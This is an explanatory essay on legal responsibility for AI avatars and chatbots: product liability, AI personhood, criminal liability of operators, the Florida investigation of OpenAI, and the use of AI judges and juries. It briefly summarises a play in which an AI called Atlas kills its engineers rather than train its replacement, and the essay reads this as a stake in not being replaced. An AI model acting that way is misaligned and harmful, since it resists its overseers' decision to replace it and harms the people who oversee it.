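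The EU's Product Liability Directive treats as a manufacturer anyone who presents themselves as one by putting their name, trademark or other distinguishing features on a product. The rule predates AI and most obviously applies to own-brand goods. It is debatable whether a face and a cloned voice are "distinguishing features" in this sense, and whether an app called "Ana's AI Coach" presents Ana as its maker. If a court answered yes to both, Ana could be strictly liable for software she had no part in writing.

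*Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built AI copies of 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The copies matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. A copy will therefore sometimes give an answer that its original would not have given, and Ana cannot know in advance which answers those will be.

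Jurcys and colleagues argue that people should be the moral and legal owners of their AI twins, since the twins consist of their personal data, and should have exclusive control over them. Ana could then withdraw her avatar from an operator that ignored complaints, which today she can do only if her licence allows it. But she would also find it harder to deny responsibility for the avatar's behaviour. The Florida court imposed a duty on those who create a risk and are in a position to control it, which at present describes the operator far better than Ana. Exclusive control would make that description fit her more closely.

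Ana may also be a claimant. If the licence limited the avatar to exercise advice, she can sue the operator for breach of contract. She might also have a claim in defamation, since an avatar that tells people in her voice to abandon their medicines makes her look dangerous, and the operator deployed it to speak to the public. Claims over the use of her image and data would fall under other law, because the UKJT's statement doesn't cover intellectual property or data protection. If someone had copied Ana without her consent, she would have made no representation to anyone, and the client would have no obvious claim against her. Both could sue whoever made the copy, if they could identify them.

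## Whether an avatar, or the people behind it, can be guilty of a crime

In Alan Stoga's play *The Trials of Atlas*, set in 2031, an AI agent called Atlas stands trial for murder before a World Court. Its engineers had told it to train its replacement, and it killed them instead. Tällberg Foundation's *The Cast of Characters* describes the trial as "a case for which no law exists". The audience serves as the jury. At a staged reading in New York in May 2026, many jurors voted guilty, but too few to convict under the fictional court's rules. The jury was hung and, according to the Tällberg Foundation, Atlas escaped.

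Before Atlas, a mock jury at the Geneva Graduate Institute tried "AI", played by a lawyer, in October 2024. She was charged with spreading fake news and with discrimination, and Swissinfo's *AI on trial* reports that she faced up to three years of "deactivation". The jury, about 200 teenage students and some members of the public, acquitted her on the two charges by 52% and 51%.

### What a crime requires

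Most crimes require a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). A criminal court also needs a defendant it has the power to convict and punish.

Atlas seems to satisfy the requirement of an act, since its conduct caused the deaths. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) accept in *Operational Agency* that a modern AI system can perform what would count as a criminal act, such as breaking into a protected computer or causing a road collision. They add that the act can be hard to locate when many systems are involved. For example, if hundreds of pricing programs each make small adjustments, a cartel may be visible only in their combined prices. The invented coach case doesn't have this problem, because one avatar gave one piece of advice to one person.

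The state of mind is harder to establish. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, distinguishes four kinds of fault. A person acts purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Mukherjee and Chang hold that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind because it is not sentient.

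This conclusion may be too quick for Atlas. The Tällberg Foundation's *The Trials of Atlas* (2026), a page about the Athens performance, asks whether it matters that an AI killer lacks feelings. It mostly doesn't matter for a murder charge, because the "malice" in the old definition of murder never required hatred, and a contract killer who feels nothing is still a murderer. If intending a death means choosing an act in order to bring it about, Atlas apparently intended several deaths. The main dispute is whether intention also requires a conscious mind. Criminal courts have not had to settle this, because their defendants have been humans, who are conscious, and companies, whose guilt depends on the people who work for them.

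A real court would not have to settle the question for Atlas either, because it could not try Atlas. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. Every legal system that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects, so a prosecutor could not charge Atlas with murder.

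### The case for making an avatar a legal person

A legislature could change this, as legislatures once did for companies. Alexander and colleagues separate two traditions that people debating AI often confuse. The law creates companies and can abolish them, so it can give them whatever rights and duties are useful. Human beings exist independently of the law, which recognises their rights instead of inventing them. Treating an avatar like a company therefore doesn't imply that it has dignity or a right to life.

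In *The Rise of AI Avatars*, Cheong (2024) makes a proposal of this kind that develops a comparison with company law from Cheong's 2022 article. An avatar with legal personality could make contracts, own virtual property and be liable for what it does, so people who dealt with it would know their legal position. Cheong also discusses a tiered system, with few rights and duties for simple avatars and more for autonomous ones. But in the 2022 article, Cheong proposed "piercing the veil" when people use avatars for fraud, identity theft or defamation. In company law, a court that does this disregards the company's separate existence and holds the people behind it liable. A court would do the same with an avatar when someone was hiding behind it.

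The proposal seems to create the problem it then has to solve. A court can go straight to the operator of an avatar that is not a legal person, but once the avatar is a person, the victim must first persuade the court to pierce the veil, meaning to disregard the avatar's separate legal status. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1991 study which found that American courts pierced the veil to reach individual shareholders of closely held companies about 40% of the time. Cheong also acknowledges that as avatars become more autonomous, their acts become harder to trace to anyone. When a fraudster types an avatar's words, it is obvious who is behind them, but Ana may never have seen the advice her copy gave.

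Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) offer a more flexible version in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful, not because of what an AI system really is, and argue that it can grant some without the others. An AI system could face sanctions without having a vote, for example, or make contracts without anyone deciding that it is conscious.

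Leibo and colleagues' main example is a system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can "arrest" and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could likewise seize the system's money or halt its software.

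Alexander and colleagues read the law on ships differently. In their view, a case brought "against" a ship or a cargo gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, without making that property a person. The judgment binds everyone with an interest in the property. If they are right, a court might be able to seize an abandoned AI system's money without the law having to recognize a new kind of person. The disagreement matters most when a system has no owner at all, because then there may be no absent human for the case to be about. Even on Leibo and colleagues' reading, the law on ships is a model for paying claims and offers little help with a murder charge, where the court has to find that the defendant deserves condemnation.

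### Why a guilty avatar would be of little use

Even if a legislature made avatars legal persons and a court convicted one, a fine would be pointless unless the avatar's makers had chosen to give it assets. Mukherjee and Chang describe one scheme meant to solve this problem, in which an AI "person" would have to carry insurance and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. The insurance would compensate victims but wouldn't punish the avatar, since the insurer would pay.

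A court cannot jail an avatar either. It could order a deactivation, as in Geneva, but that protects the public in the same way as recalling a faulty car. It is a punishment only if there is reason to think that the avatar has something to lose. Stoga's plot avoids this difficulty because Atlas kills when ordered to train a successor, which suggests that being replaced matters to it.

Companies raise a similar problem because they cannot be imprisoned. But a fine on a company makes its owners poorer and may lead to its managers losing their jobs, so it gives people a reason to behave better. A sentence passed on Ana's avatar would affect its operator only through the loss of a product, which the operator could probably replace the next day.

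The most serious objection is that the avatar would take the blame for the people who made and ran it. Mukherjee and Chang quote critics who fear a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibility. The European Parliament once recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The European Commission did not adopt the idea, and an EU advisory committee warned in 2017 that it would create a moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else bears the consequences. In the coach case, a manager who had ignored complaints could escape blame if the avatar were convicted.

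Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's statute also denies personhood to environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, so a river there could not become a legal person, as New Zealand's Whanganui River did in 2017. These laws do not change the liability of human beings and companies.

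### How the people behind an avatar can be convicted

The easiest case is when someone intended the harm. If the operator's manager had wanted the client dead and had instructed the avatar to advise stopping the drug, the avatar's lack of a guilty mind would not be a defence for the manager. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an innocent agent. If a nurse unknowingly injects a patient with poison that someone else put in the syringe, the law treats the poisoner as having killed the patient. An avatar fits this pattern, but the doctrine was made for human intermediaries, and a court could instead treat the avatar as a weapon.

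Avatars will more often cause harm that nobody intended, and a prosecutor then has to prove recklessness or negligence. Blame tends to fall on the human operator, as it did in two fatal crashes that Mukherjee and Chang discuss. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, which had designed the system and put it on public roads. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In Los Angeles, a driver whose Tesla had its Autopilot engaged pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over. The Uber driver is an imperfect example, because crash investigators found that the driver had been distracted and had failed to watch the road.

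Conversations with an avatar usually have no equivalent of a safety driver, because nobody reads each answer before the client does. A prosecutor would have to look instead to whoever decided to launch the avatar or leave it running.

The company can be a defendant too. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, American federal courts have been able to convict a company of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. Other rules require the guilty person to be a senior officer. Both approaches require a person with a guilty mind, but American courts have sometimes relaxed that requirement by combining what several employees knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, the court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among departments and should not benefit from doing so. If one employee of the operator knew that the avatar was discussing prescriptions and another knew that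 its advice was dangerous, a court could treat the company as knowing both facts.

### Operational agency, step by step

Cases are harder when no email or witness reveals what anyone was thinking. For these, Mukherjee and Chang propose looking for evidence of human fault in the AI system's design, a method they call "operational agency". It treats the system as if it had aims and foresight, but only to work out what the people who built and ran it wanted, knew and neglected.

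It begins with the system's goals as evidence of intent. They may be explicit in a reward function (the score a system learns to maximise in training) or implicit in the examples used to fine-tune a model for a particular job. Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection is direct evidence that its maker intended infringement. An instruction to maximise engagement "at all costs" points to recklessness or negligence. In the coach case, a prosecutor would want to know whether the operator had trained the avatar to prefer answers that kept clients talking over answers that sent them to a doctor.

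The system's own predictions can also be evidence of what people could have foreseen. Many commercial systems check their output and record warnings or risk scores. If the avatar's logs had flagged its answers about medicines as dangerous, the operator could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang compare such an operator to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect. They would also count the knowledge in a model's training data as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. This seems to go too far, because training data drawn from much of the internet contains warnings about nearly everything, which would make nearly every harm foreseeable. They concede that courts would have to work out the limits.

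The method then turns to the safeguards, as evidence of care. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from a 1947 judgment by the American judge Learned Hand, under which someone is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. To take invented figures, suppose that a filter for questions about medicines would have cost the operator $20,000, and that without it there was a 10% chance of an injury costing $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000, so leaving out the filter was careless. Failing to test whether users could easily get round the safeguards would also count against the company.

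Finally, Mukherjee and Chang place these findings in a graph of who influenced whom, and use it to divide the fault among the developer, those who fine-tuned the model, the company that deployed it and the user. In the coach case, the graph would run from the developer's model through the operator's instructions and Ana's material to the avatar, and then to the client. It would also include the manager's decision to leave the avatar running.

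This is a useful way to organise evidence, and much of it would suit the client's civil claim, but it is weaker support for a criminal conviction. Hand's formula comes from civil negligence, and a criminal court usually requires a much worse departure from ordinary care. The evidence from predictions establishes only what Mukherjee and Chang call constructive knowledge, meaning what someone ought to have known. This is enough for negligence, but recklessness requires that the defendant actually knew of the risk, and a warning in a log that nobody opened does not prove that. None of their five case studies is a criminal prosecution.

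### The manager who ignored two complaints

If the manager read complaints that the avatar was telling people to stop taking prescribed drugs, a prosecutor has direct evidence that the manager knew of the danger before the client was hurt, and doesn't need to infer that knowledge from the model's design.

Because the client survived, the obvious charges under the Model Penal Code are recklessly endangering another person, which requires a danger of death or serious injury, and recklessly causing bodily injury. If the client had died, a reckless manager could be guilty of manslaughter, and a merely negligent one of negligent homicide.

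The manager's lawyer could answer that the manager did nothing, and that criminal law punishes a failure to act only where the law imposes a duty to act. The prosecution could reply that the manager kept offering the service to clients, which is conduct. If the court still saw an omission, it would have to decide whether someone in charge of a dangerous product has a legal duty to withdraw it. The lawyer could also argue that the client freely chose to stop the drug, but that argument is weak because the client relied on false advice from a service the manager was still providing.

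The manager's best defence is probably that they did not understand the risk. A manager who never opened the complaints was not aware of it and is at most negligent, unless they avoided reading them because they suspected what was inside. A manager who read them but took them for a joke, or thought an engineer had already fixed the fault, may not have been reckless either. To convict, the jury would need to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the manager was reckless. In the civil claim, the client only has to show that a careful manager would have acted. It is therefore quite possible that the operator would have to pay damages while the manager was acquitted.

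If the manager were guilty, an American court could probably convict the operator too, because dealing with complaints was part of the manager's job. The complaints would not incriminate Ana or the developer unless someone had passed them on. The developer would be in a much worse position if it had received similar reports from other customers and kept them to itself.

### The Florida investigation of OpenAI

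A year after a gunman killed two people and injured five at Florida State University in April 2025, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier alleges that the accused had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus.

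Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI rests on a theory of aiding and abetting. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) states that under Florida law anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". OpenAI replied that it was not responsible for the shooting (Fortune, 2026).

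The condition in Uthmeier's remark is the weak point of the case. ChatGPT is not a person, and even a person who answers a question about ammunition is an accomplice only if they mean to help with the crime. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove that someone at OpenAI had that intention, which nobody has publicly alleged, or charge a different offence based on recklessness. Their subpoenas seem to reflect this. They demand OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as charts of its senior managers and lists of the staff who worked on ChatGPT. These documents could show who was responsible for acting on threats. The most damaging discovery would be a warning about this user that an employee had seen and ignored, the equivalent of the manager's two complaints.

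The criminal investigation does not appear to have led to charges so far. Uthmeier brought a civil case against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reported a new filing in that case at the end of September. OpenAI is also defending three civil suits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

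Uthmeier has meanwhile asked for a new law to punish companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal may mean that Uthmeier doubts whether existing law can reach OpenAI. It also assumes that a chatbot can engage in a crime, which the legislature would have to define without a chatbot's state of mind to refer to. It could ask whether a human who gave the same answers, with the same information, would have been guilty.

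### The retribution gap

In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher predicted that cases like these would leave people dissatisfied. When someone causes serious harm, people want to see a wrongdoer punished, and many philosophers think they are right to want this. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm. But a robot is not an appropriate target for retribution, and often its makers and users won't be either, because they did not intend the harm and could not have foreseen it. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher calls this the retribution gap and warns that it may lead to scapegoating.

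The argument is about punishment, not compensation. An insurer could fully compensate the client in the coach case, and the client might still feel that somebody should be condemned.

The size of the gap depends on how often nobody is at fault. Mukherjee and Chang's method would narrow it, since careless design can look like bad luck until someone reads the logs. The coach case as described may have no gap, because the manager is a plausible defendant. There would be a gap if nobody had complained and the operator had tested the avatar well. The client would be just as badly hurt, but a prosecutor who charged the manager would be doing what Danaher fears.

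Another reply, which Steven Kraaijeveld made in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), is that the urge to punish comes from psychological processes that are a poor guide to what anyone deserves. On this view, governments may have to manage people's frustrated wish for retribution, but the wish gives no reason to find somebody to punish. Danaher, too, saw an opportunity here for those who would like criminal justice to rely less on retribution. But people may still want retribution when nobody is a proper target for punishment. If courts ignore that wish, politicians may respond with laws that punish companies regardless of fault.

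Convicting the machine, as many of Atlas's jurors wanted, could also satisfy the wish. It would at least spare innocent employees, but it would also encourage the public to stop looking for guilty ones. The conviction would also be a performance, unless the machine could in some sense suffer the punishment.

The lawyer who played the AI in Geneva told the jury that people compulsively look for someone to blame, and that it would be more modern to treat mistakes as chances to learn. This is sensible advice when nobody could have foreseen the harm, but it is a poor defence for the manager in the coach case, who had already received two complaints.

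## How an AI court would reach a verdict

Suppose the manager in the invented coach case stands trial before an AI judge for recklessly causing the client's injury. The court would first find the facts, above all whether the manager read the two complaints about the avatar and understood the danger. It would then apply the law to those facts, for example by deciding whether leaving the avatar running was an act or only a failure to act.

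These tasks need different tests. Whether the manager understood the complaints has a right answer, even if nobody can now find it out. Good lawyers may disagree on the legal question even when they know every fact, so a researcher must decide what counts as correct before marking an AI judge's answer.

### What a guilt score of 92% means

The AI court in *Mercy* executes anyone whose guilt score is above 92% when the time runs out. A threshold like this can come from comparing the costs of two mistakes, a derivation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out. Let p be the probability that the accused is guilty, given the evidence, and let R be how many times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If a wrongful acquittal costs 1, a wrongful conviction costs R. A court that convicts has a probability of 1 − p of condemning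 an innocent person, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × R. A court that acquits has a probability of p of freeing a guilty one, so its expected cost is p. Convicting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × R < p

and therefore when

p > R / (R + 1)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If R is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A threshold of 92% implies that R is 0.92/0.08, or 11.5. In an ordinary civil claim the two mistakes may be equally bad, so R would be 1 and the threshold 50%. If an AI court found an 80% probability that the manager understood the complaints, it would therefore have to acquit the manager, but 80% would be more than enough in a civil claim that depended on the same fact.

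The formula doesn't provide R, which is a moral judgement. A court that uses 11.5 for prison sentences should presumably use a higher figure for executions, because an innocent prisoner can still be freed if the truth comes out. Chris Raven, the accused detective in *Mercy*, starts with a score of 97.5%. If a court thought executing an innocent man was 40 times as bad as freeing a murderer, its threshold would be 97.6%, and it would have to release him immediately. The derivation also leaves out the benefits of correct verdicts, which would move the threshold. Lawyers disagree about whether the threshold should vary with the charge.

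The number of mistakes of each kind that the court makes depends on how the scores are spread as well as on the threshold, so R alone does not predict it. Suppose that 1,000 defendants all score 95%. A court with a 91% threshold convicts them all, including about 50 innocent people, and frees nobody who is guilty. If they all score 85%, the same court acquits them all, including about 850 guilty people.

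Among 1,000 people who each score 92%, 80 are innocent if the scores are accurate. Many of the people the court convicts would score higher, so fewer than 8% of all those convicted would be innocent. But even a small court would probably execute an innocent person. One account of *Mercy* puts the number of executions at 18. If each of those people had scored 92%, and the cases were unrelated, the chance that all 18 were guilty would be 0.92 to the 18th power, or about 22%.

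### Whether anyone could check the score

These calculations assume that the stated probabilities are calibrated. In *Against Legal Probabilism*, the philosopher Martin Smith defines this as meaning that exactly n% of the people whose probability of guilt is n% are in fact guilty. He adds that there is no particular reason to assume this is true of real trials.

A weather forecaster can check calibration by counting how often it rained on the days with a 70% forecast. A court has no comparable record of who was actually guilty. Comparing the system's scores with human verdicts would show only how often it agrees with judges and juries, whose mistakes are the reason for wanting a machine. Exonerations reveal some wrongful convictions, but only where somebody kept investigating, and people have less reason to do so once the convicted person is dead. Researchers could test the system on staged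 crimes, but scores that are accurate for volunteers who pretend to steal a wallet may be inaccurate for murder suspects.

A useful score must also separate the guilty from the innocent, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. If 92% of all defendants were guilty, a system that gave every defendant a score of 92% would be perfectly calibrated, but the court couldn't use the scores to distinguish one defendant from another.

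To do that, a system must combine each piece of evidence with a starting probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of blood at a crime scene that matches the defendant's and would match 5% of unrelated people by coincidence. Suppose that before the test there was only a 1% chance that he was the source. Among 10,000 people in his position, the 100 real sources would match, and so would 495 of the other 9,900. The match makes it only about 17% likely that the blood is his. Concluding from the 5% figure that he is 95% likely to be the source is a mistake that statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. With a higher starting probability, the same evidence could produce a score above 92%, so whoever sets that probability has a large influence on the verdict.

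### When the accused has to lower the score

Raven's starting score of 97.5% is equivalent to odds of guilt of 39 to 1, and he has to lower it to 92%, or 11.5 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the accused is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Raven therefore needs evidence that is about 3.4 times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty, which is far less than proof of innocence. The theorem also supports the reviewer who objected that the film's court counts Raven's DNA in his own house against him. His DNA would be there whether or not he was guilty, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the score should hardly move.

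The threshold formula leaves out who has to produce the evidence, which matters a great deal, but only when evidence is missing. Suppose the manager in the coach case says that an engineer phoned to report the fault fixed, but there is no recording of the call. In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution would have to persuade the court that this story was not reasonably possible. Under the procedure in *Mercy*, the manager would have 90 minutes to find proof of the call, and the score would not change if the engineer didn't answer the phone.

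According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of probability thresholds accept that a court should lower its estimate of guilt when the evidence is incomplete or one-sided. A score that a court computes before the accused has answered is one-sided almost by definition. The court in *Mercy* could allow for this by starting with a lower score, which would put fewer defendants in danger.

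### Convicting on statistics alone

Even a calibrated score may not be enough to justify a conviction. In a standard philosophical example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and there is no evidence about who took part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people who consider the case think a court should not convict any of them on that basis. People have similar doubts about civil claims. If a bus hits a woman and one company owns 80% of the town's buses, few think the company should have to pay on the basis of that figure alone.

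Smith offers an argument for this reluctance. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, and the till shows that one of them paid. The police stop Joe, who says he is the one who paid. He is 99% likely to be a thief. But the evidence against the other 99 is identical, so if it is enough to convict Joe, it is enough to convict them all. Convicting all 100 would mean knowingly convicting an innocent person, and convicting only some of them would be arbitrary. Smith concludes that the court must acquit everyone, including Joe.

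The obvious reply is that convicting all 100 would produce 99 correct verdicts and one mistake, which is probably more accurate than eyewitness evidence, which courts accept. Parents choosing a justice system for their children would surely want the more accurate one. Smith answers that courts pursue accuracy partly to protect the innocent, so sacrificing an innocent person for the sake of accuracy is perverse. He compares convicting all 100 to framing an innocent man to calm a violent public. Every court makes some mistakes, but he thinks tolerating that risk is morally different from deliberately convicting an innocent person.

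A court that publishes guilt scores would struggle to maintain this distinction. If it convicts 1,000 people at a calibrated 92%, the chance that they are all guilty is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The court is practically certain that it is convicting innocent people, probably about 80 of them. A jury that never states a probability cannot make this calculation. Smith could reply that the till record guarantees an innocent person in the looting case, while nothing in the evidence guarantees one among the 1,000. But so small a difference in certainty seems to matter little morally.

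Lewis Ross (2021) distinguishes the views that courts may always, sometimes or never decide a case on sufficiently strong statistical evidence alone. Those who object to relying on such evidence disagree about what it lacks. Ross lists several explanations, including that bare statistics have no suitable causal connection to the truth and that they are not sensitive to it. The evidence against Joe, for example, would have been the same if he had been the one who paid. In the coach case, a finding that 95% of managers read safety complaints would be bare statistical evidence. A log showing that this manager opened the two messages would be different, because it would probably not exist if the manager had left them unread. A single guilt score could combine both kinds of evidence, and the manager could not tell how much of the score came from other managers' habits.

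However, the view that courts may never rely on statistics is hard to defend. Some American appeal courts have upheld convictions that rested on a DNA match from a database search, where most of the case against the accused is a figure for how rare the profile is. *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions* argues that as different kinds of incriminating statistics accumulate in a case, it becomes incredible that a court is not allowed to convict. An AI court with access to a whole city's recordings would often have many separate sources of evidence. The objection is therefore most serious when a high score depends on one fact about a group the accused belongs to.

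### Three chatbots on a jury

On 24 October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as the jury in a mock robbery trial in North Carolina. They heard the case and argued about it, without having to calculate a guilt score by a fixed method. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the law professor Joseph Kennedy designed and presided over the trial, and took the facts from a juvenile case he had once defended.

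The defendant, Henry Justus, was a Black 17-year-old at a school where 10% of the students were Black. Another student had demanded money from Victor Fehler, a white 15-year-old. Fehler testified that Justus had stood behind him with a "menacing" stare, and that he might have run away if Justus had not been there. Justus testified that he had never moved towards Fehler and knew nothing about a robbery. The prosecution argued that Justus's size and position had helped the robber. The defence answered that his presence did not prove a shared intention, and that fear and racial assumptions could have misled Fehler.

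Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and a librarian's system transcribed their words for the models as they spoke. Above the Law's *Law School Runs Mock Trial Before Jury Of AI Chatbots* objects that a machine with only a transcript cannot judge witnesses by their conduct. This mattered especially here because the dispute was about a stare and a posture, which reached the models only through other people's descriptions. How much the transcript disadvantaged the models depends on how well human jurors can tell from a witness's manner whether he is lying.

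ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok said it was "torn". After several rounds in which the models read one another's arguments, ChatGPT changed its position and all three acquitted. They agreed that the prosecution had not proved that Justus shared the robber's intention. In the real case, a judge quickly convicted the defendant, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the conviction.

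UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* contrasts the acquittal with "consistent human convictions". The evidence for that consistency is one judge's verdict and Kennedy's opinion that real trials of such a case would end in conviction "a number of times". No human jury heard the mock trial, and the real judge had heard different witnesses, so there is no human verdict on the same evidence to compare with the models' verdict. Nobody outside the original dispute knows whether the real defendant meant to help, so we cannot tell whether the acquittal was correct. A single trial also cannot show whether the same three models would acquit again, or whether ChatGPT changed its position because of the arguments or because the others disagreed.

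The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that some of the models gave an undecided answer with a confidence score of about 0.55, which is a problem whatever really happened. If 0.55 was a probability of guilt, the answer should have been an acquittal, because even someone who thought a wrongful conviction only twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal would need a 67% probability of guilt to convict. The number may represent something else, in which case it is not a guilt score.

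Eisha Jain, another UNC law professor, objected that the models argued like lawyers. She said that real jurors draw on their own lives, such as their memories of how they judged things at 15. She also doubted that an AI jury would consider nullification, a jury's power to acquit a defendant despite proof of guilt because the jurors think the case should never have come to a criminal court. Kennedy opposes AI jurors in criminal cases, but he pointed out that most American defendants never get a jury because they accept plea bargains. An AI jury would give them a trial they would not otherwise have.

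### Whom a model believes

Giving each AI juror a background could supply the life experience that Jain missed. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested this with 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 generated 500 disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each model played 12 jurors, ranging from very conservative to very liberal, and decided every case for two defendants, with and without a statement from the defendant. Together, the models produced 960 verdicts per case.

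On average, the most common verdict in a case received 64.5% of the votes, and only three of the 500 cases were unanimous. Some of this disagreement arose because Wu wanted controversial cases and counted convictions for different offences as different verdicts. Still, a defendant's verdict would depend heavily on which model and which invented juror decided the case.

The statements changed between 14% and 32% of a model's verdicts. On average they made 15 of the 20 models harsher, but the effects were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3 on a severity scale of 0 to 15. Wu suggests that an emotional appeal can look like a sign of guilt, as it sometimes does to human jurors. Whether juror and defendant had similar backgrounds mattered more. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards people like themselves, so giving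 AI jurors a life story seems to bias them.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, looked for bias in models without such backgrounds. Among other things, the study tested for the virtuous-victim effect, the tendency to think someone a better person because they have been wronged. In one scenario, a student called Lucia lends a classmate her iPad, and in a second version the classmate breaks it. Lucia behaves the same in both, but people in an earlier study of such cases rated the victim's character half a point higher on a nine-point scale. Liu ran each version ten times on five models. Their ratings of Lucia rose by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) and 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) when the classmate broke the iPad.

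Since the ratings covered trustworthiness, the effect could influence whose evidence a court accepts. In the coach case, an AI judge might find the client more believable just because the client had been in hospital, which would be a poor reason to disbelieve the manager.

Liu also tested whether models rate a sexual-assault victim lower if the victim had first consented to intimacy, as people tend to. Liu reports no such penalty, but only two versions of ChatGPT answered both scenarios, because the other models refused at least one of the questions. Both versions gave the victim the maximum of nine points each time, and ratings at the top of the scale can't reveal a difference.

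The results on the halo effect, in which one attractive trait colours unrelated judgements, were more favourable to the models. When an expert witness was connected with Yale instead of Ohio State, the models' rating of how likely a death sentence was changed by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 points for people. In a discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one for the same conduct, compared with 3 times for people. However, the human figures come from other studies with different cases, and Liu used only one scenario for each effect. The models were also erratic, with Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranging from $20 million to $325 million, so chance could affect an award much more than prestige.

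### Applying the law: a war-crimes appeal

Testing how a model applies the law is easier, because researchers can fix the facts and change only the legal materials. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) did this by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. They wanted to know whether OpenAI's GPT-4o judged like a formalist or a realist. A formalist decides by legal rules and precedent alone, regardless of sympathy for the parties. Realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences, and many think judges sometimes should.

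The experiment adapts the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, who supported Bosnian Serb forces that committed crimes against Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes, but its appeals chamber reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not shown that his help was "specifically directed" towards the crimes.

Participants played an appeal judge and had to affirm or reverse the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was, which produced four versions of the case. Some participants read an earlier decision that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and others read one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav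 Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A formalist's decision should depend on the precedent and not on which man had appealed.

Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-4o. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. From the differences they report, the shares of decisions that affirmed the conviction work out at roughly these figures:

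| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Vuković, precedent supports conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Horvat, precedent supports reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Vuković, precedent supports reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

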